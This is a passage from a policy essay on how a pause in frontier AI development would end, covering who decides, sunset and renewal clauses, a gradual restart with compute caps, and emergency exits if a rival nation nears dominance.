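MIRI would give the decision to a council that begins with only the United States and China. A small council can act quickly, but if the two members disagree, the pause continues unless the treaty provides otherwise. Within one country, an independent agency could decide based on published evidence, with a deadline and a right of appeal. Congress should not leave the decision to the president alone. Karnofsky thought a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn, was enforced unevenly, and had no effect on hardware or algorithms.

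Finally, the evidence may never come, and Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why even a good agreement can't hold indefinitely. Arms treaties lapse, as New START between the United States and Russia did in 2026. A secret project with hidden chips has time to succeed, and training becomes cheap enough for many more people to do it. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to choose between letting a secret project reach superintelligence first and abandoning the treaty to build it themselves.

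The law should therefore specify what happens if nobody has met the condition after a few years. The pause could lapse unless Congress votes to renew it. If it lapsed, the slow restart would begin, with a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. This would make a permanent ban less likely without releasing the whole overhang at once.

The rules for ending the pause in an emergency need equal care. The AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Without an agreed measure of the remaining American lead, any politician who dislikes the pause could claim that this point had been reached.
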